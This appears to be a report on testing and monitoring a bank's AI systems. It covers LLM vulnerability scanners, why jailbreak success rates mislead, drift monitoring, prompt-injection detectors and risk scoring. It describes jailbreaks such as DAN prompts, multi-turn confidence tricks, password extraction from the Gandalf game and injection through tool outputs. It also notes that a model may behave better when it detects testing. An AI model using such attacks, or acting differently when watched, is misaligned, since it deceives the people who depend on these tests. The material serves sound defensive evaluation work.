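garak is a free scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA. Its tests come in units called probes, each of which looks for one kind of failure. Suppose the bank runs the DAN probe, which holds prompts that circulated online and ask the model to play a character who can "do anything now". garak sends each prompt to the target, which can be a bare model or a complete chatbot. It sends the prompt several times, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time.

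A detector then checks every answer. The one for DAN searches for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken", which suggest that the model has taken on the role. Garak calls a match a hit and counts that attempt as a failure by the model. Other detectors use a trained classifier, for example to recognise toxic language.

At the end of the run, the bank has a log of every prompt, answer and verdict, a shorter file containing only the hits, and a web page with the pass rate for each probe and detector. garak can also compare these pass rates with those of a set of recent models. A score of +1 means the target did one standard deviation better than the average of those models. According to garak's *Calibration* page, a model can get an excellent relative score despite a low pass rate if the other models also did badly.

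The detector is the weak point. It may record a hit when an assistant mentions DAN while refusing to play along, and it records a pass when an assistant gives a forbidden answer without the expected phrase. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, because the probes share no common scale. A pass rate of 80% on one probe may be a better or worse result than 80% on another.

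### Attacks that respond to the answers

Many of garak's probes send a fixed list of single prompts, so they won't find an attack that depends on several messages. For example, a confidence trick on a bank's assistant might take five messages, starting with a harmless question about a lost card and building up to a made-up emergency.

PyRIT, a free toolkit from Microsoft, can hold such a conversation. In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) describe how the tester writes a goal and a language model acting as the attacker writes the first message. PyRIT can pass the message through a converter, which might translate it or turn it into speech, before sending it to the target. A scorer, often another language model, judges whether the reply meets the goal. If it doesn't, the attacking model uses the reply to write another message, and the exchange continues until the attack succeeds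 or reaches a limit.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this on Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera in which players try to extract a password from a chatbot at each of ten increasingly difficult levels. PyRIT, using GPT-4o as the attacker, extracted the passwords for the first four levels. This is a modest test because Gandalf does not retain earlier messages, while the attacker has access to the whole exchange, and the paper gives no results for the six harder levels.

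Commercial services also write new attacks to suit the customer's system. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) explains how the open-source scanner from the company Giskard does this. The customer describes the assistant in ordinary language. One model turns the description into a list of requirements, another writes prompts intended to make the assistant break them, and a judge checks the answers against the same list. This can find problems that a general list would miss, but it adds a new source of error. In one case, the first model invented a requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report problems, so the judge marked a good refusal to help with hacking as a failure.

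garak can generate attacks too. As Derczynski and colleagues explain, some of its probes use an attacking model, trained on conversations that had made other models fail, which writes new messages in response to the target's answers. Generated attacks have a drawback for anyone tracking progress. If the scanner writes different prompts each month, a change in the results may come from the prompts. The bank can avoid this by saving the generated prompts and replaying them.

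### What the success rate counts

Most of these tools report, as their main result, an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts judged to have produced the forbidden behaviour. Promptfoo, which sells testing software, estimates in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that choices about prompts, attempts and what counts as success can change the rate by 50 percentage points or more.

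Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the prompts had succeeded without a jailbreak. One reason is that many were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues had reported particularly high success rates in the category for political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one prompt in ten in that category clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade.

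**Attempts.** Suppose, in an invented case, that the bank's assistant gives way to each forbidden request 1% of the time and that attempts are independent. A tester who sends each request once will report a success rate of about 1%. Another tester sends each request 100 times and counts it as broken if any attempt works. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

so the second tester reports 63% for the same assistant. The second figure is the share of goals the attacker achieved, and researchers often publish it under the same name as the first.

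Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published claim that one jailbreak method was better than another, and found that the first method had 392 chances at each goal while the second had one. The first had a success rate of 89% and the second 31%, both on the same version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

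They also tried sending the unaltered prompt repeatedly, which takes no skill. With 50 tries per prompt and a setting that makes answers more varied, this succeeded on 83% of Chu and colleagues' prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, Llama 2, and most of the others less than 60%. That a jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition matters more than the exact figures, because the two studies used different judges and Llama 2 is now an old model.

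Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how often a language model picks less likely words. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts on two sizes of Llama 2 with 49 combinations of sampling settings, collecting 49 answers to each prompt for each combination. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. More random sampling made many prompts less reliable, but prompts that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, which is enough to produce at least one success given enough tries.

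The formula above converts a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate correctly only if every request has the same chance of success. Suppose that 90 of the bank's 100 forbidden requests never work and the other ten each work 10% of the time. The single-attempt rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded with only about 10% of them, while the formula gives 63%.

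The system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before each conversation. For example, a bank might tell its assistant not to discuss an account until the customer has passed an identity check. Scanning the downloaded model without those instructions tests a different system from the one customers use. The bank should test the complete assistant, but it can also learn from removing one layer of protection at a time. Brokman and colleagues note that garak works with NVIDIA's own guardrail software, so a tester can run the same probes at different levels of protection.

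### Four scanners, four models

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on the same four language models in 2024, using about 5,000 prompts in total. The table gives the success rates each scanner reported for its own jailbreak attacks.

| Model | garak | PyRIT | Giskard | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 73% | 8% | 57% | 51% |
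| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 10% | 45% |
| Mistral Small | 59% | 30% | 18% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 9% | 8% | 49% |

A company testing GPT-4o could have reported a figure anywhere from 8% to 55%, depending on which scanner it used. The scanners also rank the models differently. Command R looks the most vulnerable of the four in garak's results but almost level with the safest in PyRIT's.

Different prompts explain some of this. To find out how much the judges contributed, the researchers labelled more than 1,000 answers by hand. All four tools made errors, and the error rate in detecting successful attacks was as high as 37%, for garak. One rule-based detector recorded a refusal because the answer contained the word "unethical", although the model was saying it would produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the answer lacked an expected colon. Language models used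 as judges made subtler mistakes. One recognised harmful advice in the second half of an answer but recorded a refusal because the first half contained one.

### Changing only the judge

All of these tools have changed since 2024, but a newer study from the same company suggests that the problem has persisted. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 of three models' answers to garak's attacks in 25 categories. They scored each answer twice, once with garak's default detectors, which mostly follow fixed rules, and once with the language model Grok-4.1 as the judge. In 22 categories, the two methods disagreed on more than 5% of the answers, and in six of those they disagreed on more than half. In the category for misleading claims, they disagreed on 97%.

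The researchers used a third judge, GPT-5.2, as the reference for the 22 unstable categories. The default detectors matched its verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. The gap was widest where fixed rules had to detect harmful answers in free text. On requests for malware, the default detector matched about 21% of the verdicts and Grok-4.1 about 95%. The simple rules did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, including one that checks whether the model repeats its training data. Changing the judge could raise or lower a category's success rate by up to 33 points.

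The reference was itself a language model, so it could share some of Grok-4.1's mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers himself and agreed with the reference on 93% of them, which is reassuring but reflects one person's judgment on a small sample. The study also used garak version 0.13.2, and by October 2026 the tool had reached a pre-release of version 0.17.2.

Better judging costs little. Using Grok-4.1 as the judge for every category added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost about $15. Replacing only the 17 detectors where it offered the largest gains cost less and was slightly more accurate than using it throughout.

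### Correcting the rate for judge error

If the bank knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the success rate. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises as successful. Specificity is the share of failed attacks that it recognises as failed. They equal one minus the false negative rate and one minus the false positive rate. The judge reports a success when it recognises a real one or misreads a failure, so on average

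observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Chouldechova and colleagues give this relation in slightly different notation. Solving it for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge reports that 8% of attacks on the assistant succeeded, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then about

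(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 3.5%.

In 1,000 attempts, that means about 35 real successes, of which the judge correctly flags 32. It also wrongly flags 48 of the 965 failures. As with the bank's fraud alerts, real cases are so rare that most of the flags, 48 out of 80, are false.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. If the specificity were 0.97, the true rate would be 5.7%, and if it were 0.92, the true rate would be zero. The bank would have to label about 200 failed attacks by hand to estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within three percentage points. When successes are rare, it is easier for an engineer to read the 80 flagged answers, confirm the 32 real successes and divide that number by the sensitivity to allow for those the judge missed, which again gives about 35.

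garak's developers now test some of their detectors on labelled answers. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* page describes a file of results that includes "recall", another word for sensitivity, for hits. The file also gives recall for passes, which is the specificity. The bank could put both into the formula. But the developers have not evaluated every detector, language models supplied some of the labels, and the answers came from other systems than the bank's.

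The bank has to define a successful attack before it can measure either error rate. If the assistant confirms that a named person has an account but doesn't reveal the balance, one judge may call the attack a success and another a failure. The evaluation kit described in Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* uses a scale from 0.0 for a refusal to 1.0, with 0.3 for an answer that leaks something useful but falls short of the goal. The scale preserves more information than a yes-or-no verdict, but calculating a success rate still requires a cut-off.

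### When two rates can be compared

Suppose the bank is choosing between two models for its assistant and has an attack success rate for each. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the comparison is meaningful if two conditions hold. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, so a best-of-392 rate can't be compared with a single-attempt rate. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of that quantity, which requires prompts that actually ask for forbidden behaviour and a judge that recognises it.

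Using the same judge for both models doesn't satisfy the second condition. In an example from the paper, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge classifies about 80% of the answers from each correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures on the first system, but catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures on the second. Researchers found a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had a way of answering safely that their judges often mistook for compliance. This rarely happened with other models. The bank would need to check the judge by hand on a sample of answers from each model.

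*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that many safety tests use too few prompts to tell systems apart. With 10 successful attacks in 100 prompts, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 5% to 18%. With 15, it runs from about 9% to 24%. A difference between 10% and 15% on tests of this size could easily be due to chance.

### How much a failed attack proves

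*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that an attack with a high success rate may still be useless for telling safe systems from unsafe ones. If an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a particular assistant lowers the odds that the assistant is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure leaves the odds unchanged, because it was equally likely to fail whether the assistant was safe or unsafe.

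A fixed list of prompts is much slower to distinguish unsafe systems from acceptable ones when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that if an unsafe assistant fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000, the bank would need a clean run of about 4,400 prompts to learn as much as it does from one failure of the first campaign. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, would barely change the odds that the assistant is unsafe.

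These campaign success rates are illustrative, and Kaur's argument is theoretical. To use it, the bank would have to know how often a campaign breaks systems known to be safe or unsafe, and vendors rarely have a collection of such systems. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, which is not true if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

The theory explains why a skilled attacker who adapts to the defence is a much better test than a longer list of attacks. In studies from 2025 and 2026, such attackers defeated most of the language model defences examined, including ones that had stopped nearly all the attacks in fixed tests. Defences for image classifiers had failed in the same way years earlier.

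### Why the bank should still automate

A human tester can invent an attack that isn't on any list, but can't try hundreds of variations of it every week. Erez and colleagues' scans sent up to 1,800 prompts each. At two minutes per prompt, a tester would need 60 hours to send 1,800 prompts and judge the answers. *PyRIT* reports that Microsoft's testers have used the toolkit in more than 100 operations, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes their move from fully manual testing to manual testing supported by automation. Running many trials also lets testers estimate how likely a failure is, whereas a single conversation can show only that it is possible.

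Automated testing is most useful when the system changes. Suppose the bank fine-tunes the assistant to give shorter answers and accidentally makes it more willing to reveal account details. The engineers probably won't think to look for that, but a scan that runs automatically after every change can find it. Because the scan reuses the same prompts, the engineers can go straight to the attacks that used to fail and now succeed. 8kSec, a security training firm, recommends using garak for a first pass of this kind, then having people investigate the model's failures and turn them into permanent tests.

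A fair comparison requires the same scanner version and settings, including the number of attempts per prompt. garak can condense a run into a single score from 1 to 5, but its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* page warns that scores will probably get worse with new versions, even if the target stays the same. garak therefore provides a checksum that shows when two scores are not comparable. The page also calls relying on the score instead of the full report "a security risk".

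A permanent test loses its value if the bank trains the assistant on the same prompts. The pass rate will rise even if the model has only learned to refuse those wordings and still complies with new ones. The bank can detect this by keeping some prompts for each kind of attack out of the training data and reporting the pass rate on those alone.

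## Monitoring a deployed system in real time

Once the classifier and the assistant are live, they receive payments and messages that weren't in any test suite. Most platform vendors promise to monitor this traffic "in real time". JFrog, which sells tools for storing and releasing software, advertises "real-time monitoring and alerts" for performance and drift but doesn't state the delay. Vendors use "real time" for checks that take milliseconds, alerts that take hours and tests that may run only once a week, so a bank can easily buy one and think it has another.

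### From milliseconds to a week

A guardrail that can block a request has to finish before the customer sees the reply, so it slows every reply. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds for its own small guardrail model and 152.7 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a larger one, in the same test run. The delays depend heavily on hardware and settings, so the ratio is more informative than either number. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, reports a median of 53 milliseconds, but one check in twenty takes more than 571. The detector passes some inputs to a second stage of analysis, which probably explains the slow checks.

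Delays are more likely when an assistant uses other software, because a single reply may need several checks. If a reply needs five checks, and each has an independent 5% chance of taking over half a second, about 23% of replies will include at least one slow check. If the guardrail doesn't respond at all, the bank has to either let the message through unchecked or refuse to answer the customer.

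Other alerts count something over a stretch of traffic, so they can't stop the requests already counted. Their delay depends on how much traffic it takes to get a reliable figure. The bank's classifier flags about 10,890 of a million payments a day. If payments arrive evenly, that is about 454 an hour, and the hourly count will usually fall between 412 and 495, so a 20% rise stands out. The classifier flags an average of seven or eight payments a minute, but chance alone can produce anything from two to 13. An alert based on one-minute windows would therefore either miss the 20% rise or go off constantly.

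Scheduled tests, such as the hourly, daily or weekly runs from Robust Intelligence, are the slowest kind of monitoring. With weekly runs, a fault that starts at a random moment goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average, during which the bank's classifier handles 3.5 million payments. Unlike the faster methods, scheduled runs can repeat the attack tests done before release. Robust Intelligence says the runs also alert customers to "detected adversarial attacks", but these alerts arrive after the attack has happened.

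### What has to wait for the correct answer

A platform can record a model's inputs, outputs, confidence and response time immediately, but it can't measure accuracy until it has the correct answers, called labels. In the bank's case, a missed fraud is labelled after a customer notices the payment on a statement and complains, and someone investigates. If this takes six weeks, an accuracy figure for yesterday's payments would count nearly every missed fraud as an honest payment, making the classifier look better than it is.

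Labels take even longer to arrive in credit scoring. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over the next year. The bank has to wait 12 months to find out whether about five of them default. The assistant's conversations may never be labelled unless somebody reads them.

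Robust Intelligence's platform accepts data without labels and runs more tests if the customer supplies labels. This is sensible, but a bank that supplies no labels could see a dashboard full of passed tests, none of which measures accuracy.

### The population stability index

While they wait for labels, banks check whether their customers or payments still resemble the ones the model learned from. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts a field, such as payment amount, into *k* groups and compares each group's share in the original data, *qⱼ*, with its current share, *Pⱼ*:

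PSI = Σⱼ (*Pⱼ* − *qⱼ*) ln(*Pⱼ*/*qⱼ*).

The index is zero if no share has changed. Suppose half of the bank's payments were online and half in shops when it trained the classifier, and the split is now 60/40. Then

PSI = 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) + (−0.1) × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04.

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, so this shift would not raise an alarm. An even split has to move to about 66/34 to reach 0.1. Du Pisanie and colleagues set the threshold for a major change at 0.25, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets it at 0.2. Neither threshold is calculated from how much the shift harms a model.

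The rule of thumb also ignores the amount of data. With ten equal groups and only 100 payments, the PSI will exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if nothing has changed. Classical statistical tests have the opposite problem, because with enough data they flag even trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example of 100,000 customers whose split between men and women moves from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5. No bank would care about the difference, but a standard test finds it statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.15%. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001.

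That insensitivity is a drawback when the bank is looking for fraud. Suppose a criminal gang adds 1,000 fraudulent payments a day in a merchant category that normally has 10,000. Fraud at the bank has doubled, but the index for merchant category rises only to about 0.0001. But a single payment in a category that was not in the training data makes the index infinite, unless the software groups rare categories together.

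Averages can also hide drift. In another case that du Pisanie and colleagues describe, two customer characteristics change and push predicted risk in opposite directions. The average prediction hardly moves, so an analyst who looks only at the average will wrongly conclude that the population is stable. The bank can avoid this by monitoring each characteristic separately, but it then has many more figures that may raise a false alarm.

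### Same payments, different frauds

Even a perfect drift measure would miss some failures, because the correct answers can change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a classifier flags late-night electronics purchases and passes small grocery payments. Each day, 800 fraudsters who used to buy electronics late at night make small grocery payments instead. In the same week, a shop starts an overnight electronics sale, and 800 honest customers a day switch from small grocery payments to late-night electronics purchases, so the overall mix of payments doesn't change.

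| | Flagged before | Passed before | Flagged after | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 10,790 | 988,210 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 10,890 | 989,110 |

If the swap is exact, the PSI is zero for every field. The classifier flags as many payments as before, with the same confidence, and responds just as quickly. But its accuracy falls from 98.99% to 98.83%, and the share of frauds it catches falls from 90% to 10%. The platform can't detect the change from anything it can measure that day, so the bank will learn about it from complaints.

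Fraudsters have a strong incentive to make their payments look like everyone else's, so a bank should expect changes roughly like this one, though an exact swap is unlikely.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several products and research methods estimate a live model's accuracy from unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no such method can work in general. Suppose the bank knows everything about the old payments and their labels, and the exact distribution of the new payments. It can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new payments only if those facts and its assumptions about the change leave just one possible probability of fraud for each kind of payment. Without assumptions, those probabilities could take any value.

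Either of two common assumptions lets the bank estimate accuracy on new payments without new labels. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but a given input is as likely to be fraudulent as before, and every kind of input in the new data also appears in the old data. The bank can then reweight its old labelled payments to match the new mix and measure accuracy on those. Under *label shift*, the share of fraud changes, but frauds still look like the old frauds and honest payments like the old honest ones. The bank can then work out the new share of fraud from the new inputs and reweight the old labelled payments by class.

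The two assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. Suppose the classifier's flags double overnight, from 10,890 to 21,780 per million payments.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,800 | 11,912 |
| Frauds missed | 99 | 1,324 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 9,868 |
| Precision | 8% | 55% |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 98.9% |

If the extra flagged payments are like the old flagged ones, covariate shift holds, and the bank has nearly twice as much fraud as before. If frauds and honest payments each look the way they used to, label shift holds, and fraud has risen thirteenfold. The bank would respond very differently to each case, but it can't tell them apart from unlabelled payments. Both assumptions could also be wrong. If all the extra flags come from an electronics sale, for example, the classifier still catches 900 frauds, but its precision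 drops to 4%.

Garg and colleagues still offer a practical method, which sets a confidence threshold using old labelled data. The threshold is chosen so that the share of predictions below it matches the model's error rate on that data. If the model was wrong on 10% of the examples, 10% of its predictions fall below the threshold. The share of new predictions below the same threshold is the estimate of the new error rate. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. After the swap between electronics and groceries, however, the estimate would not change, because the classifier's confidence has not changed.

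A related method trains a second model to predict where the first one makes mistakes. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan developed it in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) and tested it on data such as house prices and credit applications. The second model was poor at predicting the size of individual errors, but it picked out between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of its picks were wrong. The method raises an alarm if the share of picked cases grows. Its limit on false alarms depends on wrong picks not becoming more common in live use, which was nearly true in the researchers' tests. This condition does not protect against missed alarms, and the method would also miss the swap.

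### Why checking every day raises false alarms

Suppose the bank avoids all of this by getting prompt labels for some payments and testing each day whether the error rate has risen. A standard test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate for one use. If the bank runs it daily on fresh data for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Repeatedly testing all the data collected so far also breaks the false-alarm limit, though more slowly because the tests overlap. In a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), a standard method with a 10% limit stayed within it when run once but soon exceeded it when rerun as data arrived. The bank could divide the 10% among all its future tests, but each test would then need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so real problems would take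 longer to find.

A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the monitor checks. Some of these tests work like a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets, payment by payment, that the error rate is above the acceptable limit. If it isn't, the bets are fair or unfavourable to him, and his chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty, however long he plays. The monitor raises an alarm when he reaches £20.

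Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper bound *U* on the error rate in the original data and a lower bound *Lₜ* on the average error rate since monitoring began. The bank chooses a tolerance *ε*, the increase it is willing to accept, and the alarm goes off when

*Lₜ* > *U* + *ε*.

If the true average never rises by more than *ε*, the chance of ever getting an alarm, even over years of monitoring, is at most the limit the bank chose. The guarantee needs no assumption about the kind of drift. Unlike a drift index, the test can also avoid alarms over harmless drift. When Podkopaev and Ramdas added three levels of fog to pictures, only the heaviest consistently worsened a model's performance enough to count as harmful.

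However, averaging over the whole period can delay the detection of new problems. Suppose the bank's error rate is 1% for 300 days and then jumps to 10%, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The average would take another 375 days to pass 6%. The bank can start a new test at every time step so that old data doesn't mask new problems, but this weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm, false alarms are only guaranteed to be at least 20 steps apart on average. To get an average of one false alarm in 1,000 days of daily testing, the bank would have to lower the limit to 0.1%.

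#### How long the alarm takes

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few labelled inputs with many unlabelled ones, because labels are expensive. A second model predicts the missing labels, and the true labels are used to correct for its errors. For example, suppose its predictions give an error rate of 4% on unlabelled payments. On labelled payments they give 3%, but the true rate is 5%. The method adds the missing two percentage points to the 4% and estimates 6%. The guarantee holds even if the second model is inaccurate, but a more accurate one lets the method raise an alarm sooner.

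The researchers tested this on an image classifier as its pictures gradually became noisier. Each time step supplied one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error crossed the limit at step 600, and the combined method raised an alarm at about step 760. A test that used only the labelled pictures raised one at about step 800, and a test that used no labels raised none during the experiment. In another test, a language model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and its average error crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only test at about step 530.

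Even the best of these practical methods took 160 steps to raise an alarm after the limit was crossed in one experiment, and 220 in the other. The usual settings also allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm. A bank that wanted to reduce that chance to 5% would wait longer, and would also have to add the time its labels take to arrive.

The labelled cases need to be a random sample of the traffic, which customer complaints are not. The bank could phone customers about randomly chosen payments and get labels within a day, but 1,000 calls would find only about one fraud. It would do better to call about suspicious payments more often and correct for this in the calculation, while still calling about some ordinary-looking payments, because those calls could reveal the switch to groceries.

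### Guardrails on live traffic

A guardrail judges one request at a time, whereas drift alarms look for changes across many. The guardrail is often a small classifier, trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, that scores each input and blocks those above a threshold. A detector for the fraud classifier might look for runs of nearly identical payments, which suggest that somebody is trying to find one that gets through. The fraudster can make these runs harder to spot by spreading the payments over many stolen cards.

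The main worry for the assistant is prompt injection through the documents and records it reads. Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors of such injections in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Many earlier tests used emails and web text, but an agent mostly reads records, lists and confirmations from other software. Liu ran the correct sequence of software calls for each task in two collections of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model or any attack, so every output was harmless and any alert was false. Liu then planted attacks and labelled what had changed from the clean results. A third collection, BIPIA, supplied attacks in emails, tables and code.

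The table shows five of the detectors. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless outputs. For the last three columns, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless inputs in that collection.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
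|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Choosing a detector by its BIPIA score would lead to PIGuard, which misses almost every attack in AgentDojo. At its normal threshold, PIGuard also gave its highest possible score to the message "Password updated." Its published training data contains 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which largely explains its success there. The training data for Horizon-Labs, the best detector for agents, resembled what agents read and did not overlap with any of the three collections.

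A detector's false alarm rate on one collection of agent tasks predicted its rate on the other fairly well, but its rate on ordinary text predicted them poorly. ProtectAI v2, a free model from 2024, flagged 0.5% of web pages but 67% of the harmless outputs in τ-bench. The bank can measure a detector's false alarm rate with little effort by running it on a day of its own assistant's records.

Liu points out that the detection rates are upper bounds because none of the attacks adapted to the detector. Liu also chose each threshold using the same harmless outputs used in the test, which helps the detectors a little.

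Other comparisons in 2026 also found that results depend on the test set. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, Protect AI's free guardrail, on a set whose harmless prompts contained language typical of attacks. LLM Guard caught none of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.29% of them at a 5% rate. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a competing product, measured false positive rates on harmless prompts of 0.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. A low false positive rate alone says little about how well a guardrail works, since one that never blocks anything has a rate of zero.

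### Five thousand false alarms a day

Suppose the assistant becomes popular and receives a million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks. The bank buys a guardrail that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, which would be a good result by the standards of Liu's test. Each day it produces

true alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alerts: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000.

About one alert in 54 is real. Reading every alert, at two minutes each, would take 170 hours a day, or 21 people working full time. If the guardrail blocks flagged requests automatically, nobody has to read the alerts, but it refuses about 5,000 harmless requests a day.

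A higher detection rate could add only five true alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500, and a rate that low is hard to verify. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 harmless τ-bench outputs, but by the rule of three, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or about 2,000 false alarms a day at the bank.

Published evaluations hide how many of a detector's alerts would be false when attacks are rare, because their test sets contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven studies of detectors that look for hijacking in records of an agent's actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They then calculated what happens when attacks are rarer. One of their own detectors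 scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one 88% of the time. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. With one session in 1,000 hijacked, the same error rates give a precision of 0.4%.

Changing only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks also moved the detector's precision at the 2% rate from 3.9% to 11.7%. Detectors trained on one collection of sessions did no better than chance on another. Abbasi and colleagues score sessions that have already ended, so even a true alert comes too late to stop the attack and can only start an investigation.

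The bank can improve precision without a better detector by checking fewer requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. Suppose only 20,000 of the million daily requests would move money or reveal account details, and these include 80 of the 100 attacks. The same guardrail would raise 76 true alerts and about 100 false ones, which one person could read in about six hours. The other 20 attacks would go unchecked, but they couldn't move money or reveal account details. The bank could also phone the customer before sending a large transfer, since a few unnecessary calls would cost much less than a theft.

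A second detector that examines only the flagged requests can help too. If it confirms 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms, the 5,095 alerts fall to about 335, of which a quarter are real attacks. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If they were trained on similar examples, they will often flag the same harmless messages, and the second check will remove fewer false alarms.

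Staff can also watch the number of alerts. During a campaign of 10,000 attacks in a day, the guardrail's daily alerts rise from about 5,100 to 14,450, and two thirds of them are real. An hourly count would quickly reveal this jump, but not a single careful attacker who sends five messages.

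## Risk scores, release decisions and legal duties

The bank now has file scans, a robust accuracy figure, an attack success rate and a stream of alerts. Someone still has to decide whether each system may go live, and platforms often condense the findings into a risk score to help.

### From a failure rate to a risk

Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its impact, for a particular use of a system. A simple way to combine them is

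expected daily loss = attacks per day × success rate × loss per success.

A robustness test estimates only how often attacks succeed. Suppose manipulated inputs fool the bank's classifier and its assistant 2% of the time each. All figures in this table are invented.

| System | Attacks per day | Successes per day | Loss per success | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud classifier | 1,000 | 20 | £60 | £1,200 |
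| Assistant that gives general advice | 100 | 2 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Assistant that can make transfers | 100 | 2 | £5,000 | £10,000 |

The success rate is the same in every row. Letting the assistant make transfers raises the risk from almost nothing to £10,000 a day, although the model has not changed. The classifier fails more often, but each failure costs less and the bank can refund the customer. If the assistant reveals someone's balance, a refund cannot undo the disclosure, and the harm is hard to value in money.

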